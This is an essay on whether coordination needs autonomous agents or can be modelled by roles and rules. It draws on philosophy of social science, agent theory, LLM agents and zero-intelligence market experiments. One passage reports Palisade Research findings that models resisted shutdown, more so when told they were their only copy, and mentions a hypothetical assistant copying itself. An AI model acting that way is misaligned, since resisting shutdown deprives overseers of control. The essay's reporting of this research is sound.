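# Does coordination among many agents require autonomous individuals, or can it be modelled through organisations?

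## What exactly is in dispute?

Many activities require coordination, as when traders settle on prices, nurses hand over a ward at the end of a shift, or computer programs divide a job between them. Social scientists, economists and software engineers all study how it comes about, but they disagree about how to explain it. Some hold that understanding coordination requires studying the individuals taking part, who have their own goals and choose what to do. Others hold that one can analyse, and even design, the roles and rules that connect the participants without any theory of their internal workings. The disagreement is older than computers, but it now matters in practice to people who build systems out of many AI programs.

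Suppose that in a small purchasing office, one agent requests a payment, a second approves it and a third pays. The approver may approve payments up to $10,000, nobody may approve their own request, and the payer pays only approved requests. Can we understand how this office behaves from the three roles alone?

Coordination can, to a fair extent, be modelled through organisations. Someone who knows the roles but nothing about the staff can predict that an approval will come before every payment (if people follow the rules), whose absence would stop the work, and that a request for $12,000 will get stuck. They cannot predict how often the approver turns requests down, or whether the requester will split the $12,000 purchase into two of $6,000, because those seem to depend on who fills the roles.

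A role, in this setting, is a position with duties, permissions and expected behaviour that different agents can fill. *From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003), a paper on designing software made of many interacting programs, describes a role by the requirements an agent must meet to get it and the authority and responsibilities that come with it. An organisation is a structured set of roles and groups, together with the agents that fill them at a given time. The paper calls the part that persists when individuals enter or leave the organisational structure, and the particular set of agents and the links between them at one moment the concrete organisation. An office that replaces all three of its clerks has a new concrete organisation with the same organisational structure.

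An institution is a lasting system of rules that governs how participants interact, such as a market, a court or a peer-review process. The ban on approving one's own request belongs to an institution. Accountants apply it in many firms, and it would remain in use if this office closed.

### Explanation, existence, design

Suppose the office pays a forged invoice for $9,000, and a manager asks why. The dispute here is about which facts an explanation of a coordinated outcome must cite. She could cite the rules, which require the approver to check amounts but don't require anyone to check suppliers. Or she could cite the approver's belief that the requester had already phoned the supplier. Methodological individualists hold that a complete explanation must ultimately cite what particular people believed and wanted, while methodological holists hold that it sometimes need not.

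A claim about existence concerns what an organisation consists of. The office may be just three clerks and their habits. Some philosophers think that a collective with the right internal arrangement is itself an agent, called a group agent. If the office is one, it is more than the clerks and their habits.

A claim about design concerns what an engineer must specify to build such an office out of software. In agent-centred design she specifies each program's beliefs, goals and actions, while in organisation-centred design she specifies the roles, groups and rules and leaves the rest to whoever writes the programs.

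These claims do not follow from one another, though people treat them as if they did. An office may consist of nothing but its members, yet the best explanation of what it did may cite only its rules. For example, if nobody had the duty of checking suppliers, a forged invoice would have gone through under almost any approver. An engineer may also successfully specify an office by roles alone, then find that she cannot explain its first failure without reading the records of one particular program. Success in design therefore lends only limited support to a claim about explanation, and hardly any to a claim about existence.

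### What "without autonomous agents" can mean

The phrase "without autonomous agents" is similarly loose. An analyst who says she can model the purchasing office without them might mean any of the following.

- She mentions no participants at all. Her model is a flow of events, in which a request leads to an approval and an approval to a payment.
- She mentions participants but leaves their insides open. Whoever fills the approver's role may approve up to $10,000, and this could be a careful accountant, a bored one or a program.
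- She describes the participants and finds that they have no autonomy. Three short scripts run the office, each doing the one thing that its code allows.

Leaving the insides open is a much weaker claim than leaving the participants out. It is compatible with every clerk being as autonomous as one likes, since an analyst who does not describe a clerk's beliefs has not denied that he has any. It also lets the analyst write down rules that a bare flow of events cannot capture. The ban on approving one's own request is such a rule:

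for every request r, requester(r) ≠ approver(r)

This formula doesn't refer to what anyone thinks, but it does require individuals and a way to tell one from another. A chart that shows only an approval following each request is not enough, because one clerk doing both jobs would satisfy it. The analyst could label each event with the party that performed it, but that would reintroduce individuals into the model.

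How much do organisational models actually claim? Ferber and colleagues make a good test case, because they offer their principles as a kind of manifesto for designing systems from a purely organisational perspective. One of the principles keeps beliefs, desires, intentions and goals out of the organisational description altogether, and they add that ant colonies are as much organisations as human enterprises are. That sounds radical. Yet the first feature they list of an organisation is that agents make it up, and the formal rules of their model range over agents from the start. One of these rules is

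∀x:Agent, ∃g:Group, member(x,g)

or, in words, every agent is a member of at least one group. Ferber and colleagues also write that designers need not throw mental states away, and that relating the agents' cognitive abilities to the organisation is work for "a second phase".

So even the manifesto claims only that a designer can postpone describing the participants. More moderate organisational models presumably rest on no stronger claim. The fact that real offices contain people with minds does not contradict this claim. A case would count against it if no set of roles and rules produced the wanted behaviour until the designer added something about the participants' internal workings.

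The claim that the participants have no autonomy is different because it is a factual claim about particular participants. It can be true in one office and false in another, so nobody can derive it from a model that doesn't specify how participants work internally. Testing it requires knowing first what an agent is, and then what autonomy is.

### Agents and their autonomy

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent". In *Intelligent agents*, an early survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses people who work on AI. They distinguish a weak and a strong usage. In the weak usage, an agent is a computer system that operates without direct intervention by others, interacts with other agents, responds to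 changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. In the strong usage, its designers also describe or build it in terms normally applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Ferber and colleagues require less than either usage, counting as an agent any active, communicating entity that plays a role in a group, whether it is as reactive as an ant or as clever as a human.

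The dispute is about agents that represent their surroundings, have goals and act to pursue them. In software, "agent" often means any active component that can send and receive messages. People who use the word in different senses can therefore seem to disagree when they don't. The claim that coordination needs agents that send messages is compatible with the claim that it doesn't need agents that hold beliefs.

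One difficulty is that we can attribute beliefs to almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which can coherently be treated as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. This description isn't useful, because we already have a simpler mechanical account of the switch. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires beliefs, desires and the like. By this criterion, the payer in the purchasing office is not an agent if it is a ten-line script that pays whatever carries an approval, but an approver who weighs a supplier's history against the urgency of the order probably is.

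Wooldridge and Jennings define autonomy as operating without direct intervention by others and having some control over one's actions and internal state. They cite the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who argues in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is a relation. In a set of lecture slides, Castelfranchi (2011) explains that an agent is autonomous from someone, in some context, with respect to some goal. There is therefore no clear answer to whether the payer is autonomous in general. It may be autonomous from the requester, who cannot order a payment, but not from the approver, whose approval it has to wait for.

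Castelfranchi also distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, and understanding the dispute about organisations requires a further kind that concerns rules. Executive autonomy means carrying out a task without step-by-step direction. The payer has it if it decides for itself which approved request to pay first and what to do when the bank rejects a transfer.

Goal autonomy is taking on another's goal only when this serves a goal one already has. Castelfranchi calls having goals of one's own the complete form of autonomy. Say the requester wants $9,000 approved by Friday. An approver with goal autonomy will make this its own aim only for the sake of something it already wants, perhaps a working factory, perhaps a quiet afternoon. An approver that took over the goal of everyone who wrote to it would approve everything. (A script that merely compares the amount with the limit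 would resist the requester as well, but only because it has no means of taking on anyone's goal.)

Norm autonomy is the ability to decide whether to comply with a rule. Suppose a factory has stopped and needs a $10,400 repair, but the approval limit is $10,000. An approver with norm autonomy can keep to the limit or break it. If the office's software blocks every approval above $10,000, even a highly capable approver can't make that choice, so norm autonomy depends on the setting as well as the agent.

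A program can have a great deal of executive autonomy without having any of the other kinds. The individualist's case depends on participants who choose, and completing a long task unsupervised does not show that a program chooses its goals or its rules.

### When the clerks are language models

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece (a token) at a time. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives instructions, a record of the work so far and a list of tools, such as a search function or a payment form, and writes a reply. If the reply contains a tool call, ordinary software carries it out, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes models used this way as decision-making components. A simple request may need only one call, but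 a harder one requires the model to combine several and keep track of intermediate results.

An engineer could staff the whole purchasing office this way with three copies of one model. Each copy gets a different instruction, such as "you approve or refuse payment requests", and different tools, so that only the copy acting as payer can reach the bank. A role then consists partly of text the model reads and partly of permissions the surrounding software enforces.

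Such clerks plainly have executive autonomy, but goal autonomy is harder to judge. Castelfranchi distinguishes goals that someone writes into a system from outside, which leave it no real choice, from goals that an agent adopts in response to an order or a norm. A sentence in a model's instructions could supply either kind. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in a law article, *How to Count AIs*, that AI agents already pursue goals of their own, which emerge from training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls. They require only that a system act as if it were pursuing goals. Castelfranchi also requires an architecture that gives the agent control over its own beliefs and goals, and behaviour alone may not show whether a system has one.

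AI agents, unlike human clerks, are also hard to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, and ask whether this is one agent or eighteen. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) go through the candidates for the individual behind a language model's behaviour. It might be the model itself, the abstract function defined by its design and trained parameters, but that function does not change during a conversation and produces very different behaviour in different contexts. It might be the hardware, but providers can send successive steps of one conversation to machines in different states, and one chip can serve many conversations at once. It might also be the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*,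 prefers an entity bound to the thread of the conversation, which on his view can survive even if the provider switches to another model halfway through.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He thinks little more than the written transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to sustain a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also carries forward internal results from every earlier position in the text. They count 64,000 such links feeding into the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards. They favour the virtual instance over the older candidates, though they think two views based on the persona a model adopts are also serious contenders.

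The definition of an individual matters to the purchasing office because of the ban on approving one's own request. An office staffed by three copies of one model breaks the ban with every approval if the individual is the model, but always complies if the individual is the conversation and each clerk works in its own. Describing the office by its roles has a real advantage here, because an engineer can give the ban a definite meaning by counting accounts and permissions, without settling what an individual is. But firms have the ban to get a second look from someone who does not share the requester's mistakes or interests. Whether a second copy of the same model provides one depends on what the copies have in common, which a list of accounts does not show.

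Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals. They describe twins who are each content as long as either one gets what she wants, and argue that the law should treat such a pair as one agent, since punishing one twin alone would deter neither. They also cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. When Palisade told models that the computer they ran on held their only copy, those that had already resisted being shut down resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. The evidence is weak, since a change of wording can alter a model's behaviour for other reasons.

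Their own proposed remedy is an organisation, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. They expect that competition for money and computing power would push each such entity towards a single coherent set of goals, so that courts could treat it as one agent without settling how many AIs it contained. Nobody has yet run such an entity to test this.

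## Must an explanation of an institution go through individuals?

Methodological individualists think that citing the purchasing office's rules does not finish the explanation of why it paid the forged invoice. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: institutions consist of people and the relations between them.
- Premise 2: only people do any causal work in an institution.
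- Conclusion: an explanation of what an institution does must cite people's actions and their reasons for acting.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. Air molecules do all the pushing inside a tyre, yet we can explain why it burst by citing the pressure, without mentioning any particular molecule. Individualists therefore need a reason to think people are a special case, and leading individualists gave different reasons.

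The sociologist Max Weber, who worked out the doctrine in *Economy and Society* (1922), accepted talk of a firm's plans or a state's losses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, he asked only that sociologists treat such collectives as the results of what particular people do, because he thought we can understand people in a way that we can't understand anything else in social life. Apologising for a cough, for example, is an action whose motive we can grasp, while the cough itself is mere behaviour. On Weber's view, we don't really understand a larger event unless we know why the people involved acted as they did.

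The economist Friedrich Hayek applied this to prices. An analyst might find that the price of wheat always moves with the date of the first frost. Hayek thought that we cannot understand this pattern until we know that an early frost cuts the harvest, so sellers compete less and buyers compete more. He did not assume that people intend what they bring about. His example is a path in the woods. Each walker picks the easiest way through and flattens the undergrowth a little, making that way slightly easier for the next. The walkers eventually coordinate on a path that nobody planned, but Hayek still explains it through each walker's choice.

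In the 1950s the philosopher J.W.N. Watkins gave a version closer to the argument above. He called individuals the "ultimate constituents" of the social world, and he distinguished half-way explanations, such as one that links inflation to unemployment, from rock-bottom explanations that reach individuals. This version is harder to defend than Weber's. Watkins's teacher Karl Popper had denied that the social sciences need a special kind of understanding, and without that need Weber's reason for preferring actions disappears. Critics such as Leon Goldstein and Steven Lukes concluded that what remained was a claim about what exists, presented as a rule of method. Watkins also allowed that a half-way explanation can be true, which leaves it unclear why anyone must go further.

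Probably the best argument for going through individuals is that people who stop at the social level make mistakes. Some Marxists held that capitalists maintain a "reserve army" of unemployed workers in order to keep wages low. In the 1980s the philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that each capitalist would then have to stop hiring while another worker would still earn him a profit, although most of the benefit of low wages would go to his rivals. So capitalists as a class may gain from unemployment without any of them having a reason to create it. This is a strong argument for checking what individuals have reason to do. It shows that social-level explanations can go wrong in a characteristic way, but not that every such explanation is incomplete.

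### Coleman's diagram

The sociologist James Coleman drew a diagram that has become the usual picture of what individualists ask for. It starts with a social condition, goes down to individuals, moves across from their states of mind to their actions, and comes back up to a social outcome. The shape resembles a boat, and people often call it Coleman's boat. Written on one line, it is

social condition → individuals' beliefs, desires and opportunities → individuals' actions → social outcome

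The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* illustrates explanation through individuals with the claim that the Protestant ethic caused the rise of capitalism in the West. On this account, the ethic led individuals to adopt certain values, which led them into new kinds of economic behaviour, and this behaviour, added up over many people, produced capitalism. A similar explanation of the forged invoice would begin with the fact that no role includes checking suppliers. The approver therefore sees no need to look and believes that someone has phoned, so he approves the invoice and the office pays.

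This demand is milder than the conclusion of the argument above. Someone who uses the diagram can cite social conditions as causes and describe individuals by their roles, but cannot stop at a direct link from one social fact to another. Individualists who make this demand usually say that explaining something means showing the mechanism that produced it.

Holists reply that there are also mechanisms below the level of individuals. Nerve cells connect the approver's belief to his click, and a further mechanism underlies the nerve cells. If a missing mechanism makes an explanation incomplete, then Coleman's diagram is incomplete too. The parts of a large social unit can also be smaller social units, as when someone explains a state's conduct through its ministries. Weber can answer the point about nerve cells, because he holds that we understand actions through reasons and that nerve cells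 add nothing to this understanding, but an individualist who cares only about mechanisms has no obvious reason to stop at people.

### Many individuals, one result

Most holists today accept that social facts supervene on facts about individuals, meaning that two offices could not differ socially unless their people (or perhaps their equipment) also differed in some way. Supervenience still allows different arrangements of individuals to produce the same social fact, and often a great many could. Being a bureaucracy, for example, is multiply realisable, because countless combinations of people, beliefs and relationships would make one up.

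The philosopher Harold Kincaid argued against individualism in *Reduction, Explanation, and Individualism* (1986). He held that theories about social kinds do not reduce to theories about individuals, and that supervenience does not entail that an individualist theory can explain everything. To restate a generalisation about bureaucracies in terms of individuals, we would need one description that fits all bureaucracies, but all we can get is an endless list of alternatives: these people with these beliefs, or those people with those beliefs, and so on. A critical note published in 1990, *Methodological Individualism and Explanation*, replied that an individualist can reinterpret the social terms and so explain social phenomena. Kincaid's argument also relies on a strict model of what it takes to reduce one theory to another, which philosophers of science have criticised on other grounds.

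A more modest version avoids these troubles. In *Supervenience and explanation*, Kincaid (1988) granted that lower-level theories do explain, but argued that they may leave unanswered important questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give the example of a rise in unemployment followed by a rise in crime. An individualist may accurately list the people who lost their jobs, became frustrated and turned to crime. But the list doesn't show that if those people had kept out of trouble, others in the same position would probably have offended instead. The explanation that unemployment rose does include this information, even though it is shorter and names no one.

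List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, turned this idea into a criterion. They start from the view that a cause is something that makes a difference. Write S for a social property, P for the particular combination of individual facts that realises it on this occasion, and E for the outcome. S is a cause of E if

- when S holds, E occurs, and
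- when S does not hold, E does not occur.

Suppose that S would have led to E whichever combination of individuals had realised it, and that without P another combination would have realised S. P then passes the first half of the test but fails the second, because E would have happened without it. So S made the difference, not P. List and Spiekermann call such a relation between S and E microrealisation-robust, and argue that it calls for a social-level explanation. One of their illustrations is the failed climate summit in Copenhagen. They suggest that it failed at least partly because there were so many parties with no common interest, and that somewhat different delegates would have failed as well.

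The criterion also supports some individual-level explanations. In the purchasing office, the missing duty to check suppliers is a good candidate for a social-level cause, since most approvers would have let the forged invoice through. But if the requester splits the $12,000 purchase in two, and most requesters would not have done so, the explanation has to mention her. Which kind of explanation an event needs is therefore an empirical question. One can investigate this with the substitution test, by replacing the participants while the rules stay fixed, or the rules while the participants stay fixed, and seeing which change alters the outcome. Economists have carried out a version of this test with simulated markets.

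Some philosophers defend premise 2 by arguing that a social property can't cause anything, because the individuals who realise it already cause all of its supposed effects. List and Spiekermann's answer depends on understanding causes as difference-makers. If causing something instead means physically bringing it about, then people and their machines do the causing, and premise 2 looks safe. Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people who ask for an explanation often want to know what made the difference.

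### How far do social regularities hold?

Individualists have a good reply, which is that these regularities survive only some changes in the individuals. Rising unemployment raises crime only if enough people would respond to losing their income by stealing. The missing duty lets forged invoices through only if few approvers check suppliers out of curiosity or conscience, and an office staffed entirely by former fraud investigators would probably have caught this one. Each regularity holds only while facts about individuals stay within certain bounds, and nobody can state those bounds without referring to individuals.

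Watkins's own example of a half-way explanation illustrates the danger. For years, unemployment in countries such as the United States and Britain had tended to fall when inflation rose. The economist Milton Friedman warned in the late 1960s that this pattern would fail once workers and firms came to expect inflation and set wages accordingly, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Even a rough account of how people form expectations made it possible to foresee this, but knowing the pattern alone did not.

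The reply does not restore the original conclusion, because all explanations rely on background conditions. We accept that a ball broke the window without needing a theory of glass, even though the ball would not have broken a steel plate. The facts about individuals that set the bounds can also be very coarse. To explain the forged invoice, it may be enough to know that most clerks don't check what nobody asks them to check, without knowing what this approver was thinking. This is consistent with Weber's view that sociologists should explain actions through a model of a typical agent rather than the actual motives of particular people.

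Sometimes an account of individuals' motives adds little to an explanation. Violent crime fell steeply in the United States during the 1990s. New York and San Francisco policed their streets very differently but saw similar declines, which counts against explanations that credit policing. Suppose criminologists eventually traced the whole decline to a fall in the number of young men. They would have learned something important without understanding offenders' motives any better.

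The reply is strongest when someone wants to apply a regularity to new participants or new rules. An accountant who has seen a hundred offices run well under the same payment rules has good evidence that the next one will too, if similar people staff it. If the new clerks are very different, her evidence is much weaker, and she needs to find out how much the old offices' success depended on their staff.

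### Social facts inside the individualist's account

So far the argument has assumed that we can describe individuals first and add the social facts later. The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that economics had ever done this. In *Methodological Individualism and Social Knowledge* (1994), he argued that economic models regarded as individualist already contain irreducibly social elements, such as markets and shared information.

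The textbook model of a competitive market derives the quantities traded from individual choices, but each buyer and seller responds to a price that no individual chooses. The model also needs rules about who owns what and which exchanges count as valid. Technical knowledge raises a similar problem. Once a chemist publishes a method, firms that have never heard of her can use it, and it is hard to say which individual the knowledge then belongs to.

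Ordinary descriptions of people at work also depend on institutions. The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum observed in 1955 that we can't say what a bank teller is without mentioning a bank, or what a bank is without mentioning things such as contracts and legal tender. Likewise, an approver's click releases $10,000 because he is the approver, while the same click by a visitor would release nothing. Explaining the payment by "the approver's decision" therefore already refers to his office.

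Whether this refutes individualism depends on what individualists require. Hodgson, in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*, points out that they often don't make clear whether explanations should refer to individuals alone or also to the relations between them. Hardly any explanation in economics refers to individuals alone, but if relations count, and include prices, property and offices, few moderate holists would disagree with individualism. Premise 1 is plausible because it mentions relations, but the conclusion mentions only actions and reasons.

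An individualist could correctly answer that earlier individuals made markets and prices, and there are serious theories of how conventions arise among people who start without them. But those earlier individuals already had a language, families and customs. An individualist who wanted a starting point with no social facts would have to imagine people as Thomas Hobbes asked his readers to, as if they had sprung up like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. Weber's individualism never required this, because he left open what people's reasons contain, and those reasons can refer to banks and offices.

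### Are people all there is?

Philosophers who reject the individualist's conclusion have mostly accepted premise 1. According to Guala's *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, the received view is that social reality depends entirely on individuals, although this doesn't settle how to explain it. Brian Epstein thinks this view concedes too much to the individualist. In *The Ant Trap* (2015), he argues that even a group's actions and intentions often depend on more than those of its members.

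The title of Brian Epstein's *The Ant Trap* refers to the habit of seeing society as a kind of ant colony, made up of its members and what they do. In the Tufts Now interview *Rethinking the Social Sciences* (2015), he says that the US Supreme Court would continue even if all nine justices went away. He describes Apple as made up of physical parts, contracts, other institutions and past events as well as people.

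Epstein distinguishes the grounds of a social fact from its anchors. The grounds are the facts that make it true. A payment is approved, for example, because a certain clerk clicked a certain button. The anchors are whatever set up the rule that clicking the button counts as approval, perhaps a board resolution from years ago. The claim that threatens premise 1 concerns grounds. Suppose that a company's uninsured warehouse burns down while everyone connected with the company is asleep. If the loss is large enough, the company is now insolvent, so a social fact has changed without anyone doing anything or changing their mind.

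Guala replies that individualists don't need every social fact to depend on individuals, only the properties that let social scientists generalise from one case to others. On this view, the fire matters to social science once people find out about it, when creditors demand their money and staff look for other jobs. That seems right for most of what sociologists study. It is less convincing when the consequences don't depend on people finding out, for example if a bank's software detects the loss and freezes the company's account before anyone wakes up. Premise 1 probably needs to allow for equipment and records as well as people. An individualist can accept this fairly easily, but a model that contains only the staff will sometimes leave out the cause.

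### Where the actors come from

The sociologists John Meyer and Ronald Jepperson object to this starting point. In *The "Actors" of Modern Society* (2000), they argue that social theorists treat the actor, a bounded unit with its own interests and the capacity to pursue them, as natural, when it is constructed by modern culture. On their account, people once attributed the power to shape events to gods and natural forces, and over centuries Western culture moved that authority into society, giving it first of all to individuals, organisations and states. On this view, culture both authorises actors to act and prescribes how they do so.

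Meyer and Jepperson think that this explains why actors resemble each other so closely. Universities and firms in different countries have mission statements and strategic plans, and often do something quite different from what the plans describe. If organisations devised whatever served their own purposes, we might expect more variety and a better match between plan and practice. The evidence is suggestive at best, because imitation and competition for the same funds could also produce similar organisations.

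The thesis also has a mild reading and a strong one. The mild reading, that institutions shape what people want and how they present themselves, is easy to accept. The philosopher Daniel Little makes the related point in Understanding Society's *Downward causation* (2018) that lasting social arrangements can change the properties of the actors who live within them. The strong reading, that people would have no goals without modern culture, is much harder to believe, because people had goals long before it. The mild reading is compatible with Coleman's diagram, whose first step goes from a social condition to what individuals believe and want. But it counts against treating preferences as fixed, as many economic models do. If an office makes its clerks cautious by punishing every mistake, their caution only partly explains how the office runs.

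### Individuals without autonomy

The individualist's argument doesn't require autonomy. Premise 2 requires that people cause things, and the conclusion requires that they have reasons. A person can meet both requirements while taking every goal from someone else. For example, an approver who adopts the aims of whoever sent the message he read last has no goal autonomy. But he has reasons for each approval, and we can't explain the office's payments without him, since they vary with the order in which he reads his messages.

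An explanation can go through individuals without appealing to their reasons. Many social scientists now use models in which people act largely from habit and tacit knowledge. Another example is the finding that stepparents kill very young children in their care far more often than biological parents do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the difference may lie in an involuntary response that inhibits aggression, which people can describe only by calling a child cute. If this is right, the explanation depends on what happens inside individuals, but little on their choices.

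The unemployed people in Jackson and Pettit's example may each have thought hard about whether to steal, but the social-level explanation is no worse for leaving that out. Di Iorio (2013), in *Nominalism and Systemism*, defends the individualist's idea of an autonomous actor and argues that it is compatible with studying society through its organised structure. In *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (Understanding Society, 2023), Little distinguishes more generally between the question of how free individuals are with regard to social structures and the question of which level has priority in explanation.

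An individualist who wants to include autonomy in the explanation therefore has to show that the outcome depends on it. Suppose an office's software does not enforce the $10,000 limit, and one approver applies the limit without thinking while another has norm autonomy. When the stopped factory needs its $10,400 repair, the first refuses and the second may approve it, so an explanation of what happened has to mention this difference between them. Both approve a routine $300 order, so an explanation of that approval does not need to mention autonomy.

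## How much of the coordination comes from the rules and how much from the participants?

A manager could use the substitution test to find out whether it matters who the approver is. She would give the job to someone else, keep every rule the same and see whether the payments change. She could also test a rule by keeping all three clerks and changing only that rule, perhaps by lowering the approval limit to $5,000.

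Suppose a manager replaces her clerks and just as many forged invoices get through, but a new duty to check suppliers stops most of them. In that case, the rules made the difference to how many forgeries got through. The answer may differ for another outcome, such as how long a payment takes. It also depends on which replacements she tried, because replacing one careful clerk with another doesn't show what would happen with a careless one.

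Economists have used laboratory markets for decades to test how much coordination comes from the rules and how much from the participants. Real offices rarely allow a clean test because new rules and new staff tend to arrive together.

### Traders who bid at random

In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asks, and a trade takes place when a bid and an ask meet. Modern securities markets mostly work this way. In the laboratory version, the experimenter gives each buyer a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. If a buyer with a value of 100 pays 70 to a seller with a cost of 50, she gains 30 and he gains 20. The trade creates a surplus of 50, which is the value minus the cost and does not depend on the price. A market's efficiency is the surplus its traders create as a percentage of the largest surplus they could have created.

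The economist Vernon Smith found in 1962 that people trading under these rules quickly approach the equilibrium price, at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell, and that they capture nearly all of the surplus. Economists usually attribute this to traders pursuing their own profit.

Gode and Sunder (1993) tested that explanation in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* by replacing the people with programs that bid at random. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the idea came from a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Six buyers and six sellers, mostly MBA students, traded with each other. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and their prices soon settled in the low eighties, although none of them knew the market's overall supply or demand.

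The students then wrote programs to trade in their place, and they wanted their teachers to enter one too. The teachers' program was one line of code. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory, did not learn and did not try to make a profit, but it could not make a losing trade. Twelve copies of it reached an efficiency of around 99%, virtually the same as the students. Sunder and his colleague spent months looking for a bug in their software that would explain this result. They found many bugs, but none that explained it.

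Gode and Sunder also ran markets in which random traders had no restriction against losses and could pay more than a unit was worth to them or sell below cost. Gjerstad and Shachat point out in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that these markets did not reach efficient outcomes. With the restriction, markets of random traders were about as efficient as markets of MBA students. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

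### What the no-loss rule secures

A smaller market shows why this can happen. Three buyers value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and three sellers have costs of 30, 50 and 70. In the best outcome the buyers at 100 and 80 buy from the sellers at 30 and 50, and the other two stay out:

(100 + 80) − (30 + 50) = 100

Random traders may well end up with different pairs. Say the buyer at 100 buys from the seller at 50, the buyer at 60 from the seller at 30, and the buyer at 80 from the seller at 70:

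(100 − 50) + (60 − 30) + (80 − 70) = 90

Nobody has lost anything, but the total surplus is 10 less than it could have been because the buyer at 60 and the seller at 70 took part.

The buyer at 60 and the seller at 70 are the only pair who can't trade with each other without a loss. So if everyone keeps trading until no profitable trade remains, either those two are left over and the surplus is 100, or all six have traded and it is 240 − 150 = 90. The traders therefore get at least 90% of the maximum surplus, however foolish they are.

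In this market, three trades would yield 90 even without a no-loss rule. The rule becomes important once there are more people who shouldn't trade. If a buyer who values the unit at 20 and a seller whose cost is 110 join, the highest possible surplus is still 100, but the surplus is 260 − 260 = 0 when all eight trade regardless of losses. Under the no-loss rule, neither newcomer can trade with anybody, so the others still get at least 90.

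Whether they get 90 or 100 depends on who meets whom. If pairs met at random and traded whenever neither side would lose, they would reach 100 only one time in six and average about 92. The double auction improves on this because the highest bid has priority. When buyers bid at random, one with a value of 100 outbids one with a value of 60 seven times in ten, so the cheap units are often gone before the buyer at 60 can get one.

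Sunder lists three ways for a market to lose surplus: traders make losing trades, they fail to make profitable ones, or worse-placed traders displace better-placed ones. The no-loss rule prevents losing trades, and the auction limits displacement by giving priority to better offers. Sunder calculated that expected efficiency never fell below about 80% in a simplified double auction with one well-placed buyer, one well-placed seller and unlimited numbers of worse-placed rivals.

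The remaining problem is missed profitable trades, which Gode and Sunder's random traders avoided only because they could keep drawing new prices until something matched. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops the assumption of repeated draws. Without it, avoiding losses was no longer enough for an efficient market, and learning, which had slightly lowered efficiency before, raised it sharply. So the finding that traders needn't learn depends partly on a rule that gives them many chances.

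### Is avoiding losses a rule or a trait?

Gjerstad and Shachat make a more basic objection to Gode and Sunder's description of the no-loss restriction as a budget constraint, and so as part of the market. A market can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because nobody else knows that value. Gjerstad and Shachat write that to enforce such a rule, the organisers would have to interrogate buyers about their values and confiscate their spare cash.

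They read the restriction as a fact about the traders, who accept only trades that don't leave them worse off. Comparing the two kinds of random trader then means changing the participants while keeping the rules fixed, and this changes the outcome a great deal. Sunder considers the restriction so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the limits that markets do impose on spending.

Gjerstad and Shachat seem right about markets where people decide for themselves what things are worth. But if an engineer assigns every program its value in advance, the software can refuse a losing bid, and avoiding losses becomes one of the market's rules. Similarly, the purchasing office's software can block a payment of $12,000, because the amount is on the form, but it can't block the purchase of a machine the factory doesn't need.

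Even if avoiding losses counts as a trait of the trader, it falls far short of autonomy, because a trader can avoid losses without choosing its own goals or understanding the market. The objection therefore weakens the claim that rules alone are enough, but gives little support to the claim that coordination needs autonomous participants.

### Prices

Gode and Sunder also claimed that the market's structure plays an important part in bringing prices to equilibrium, but this claim has held up less well. In the market with three buyers and three sellers, the equilibrium price lies between 60 and 70. But the buyer willing to pay up to 100 and the seller willing to accept as little as 30 can still trade at 35 or 95. The surplus is 70 at either price, and the price determines only how they split it.

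In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the equilibrium, by an amount predictable from probabilities alone. Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of 50, and three buyers each value a unit at 100. Real sellers would undercut one another until the price was close to 50, because seven of them will sell nothing. Random sellers don't undercut on purpose, so trades happen at various prices between 50 and 100, and the average stays above 50.

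Prices among random traders also vary widely from one trade to the next. Gjerstad and Shachat measured a typical standard deviation of 8.53 among random traders and 1.70 among people. It was 1.74 among programs with a modest ability to learn, which use past bids and asks to estimate how likely others are to accept a price, then choose the price with the highest expected profit. Stable prices therefore seem to require participants who respond to what they see, but who need not be especially clever.

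*The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) takes random trading outside the laboratory, using data from the London Stock Exchange to test a model in which orders arrive at random. The model is based on the idea that a market's constraints sometimes dominate its members' strategies. It derives statistical properties of the market from the rate at which orders arrive. It doesn't explain why people place orders at that rate, so at best it covers what happens once they have decided to trade.

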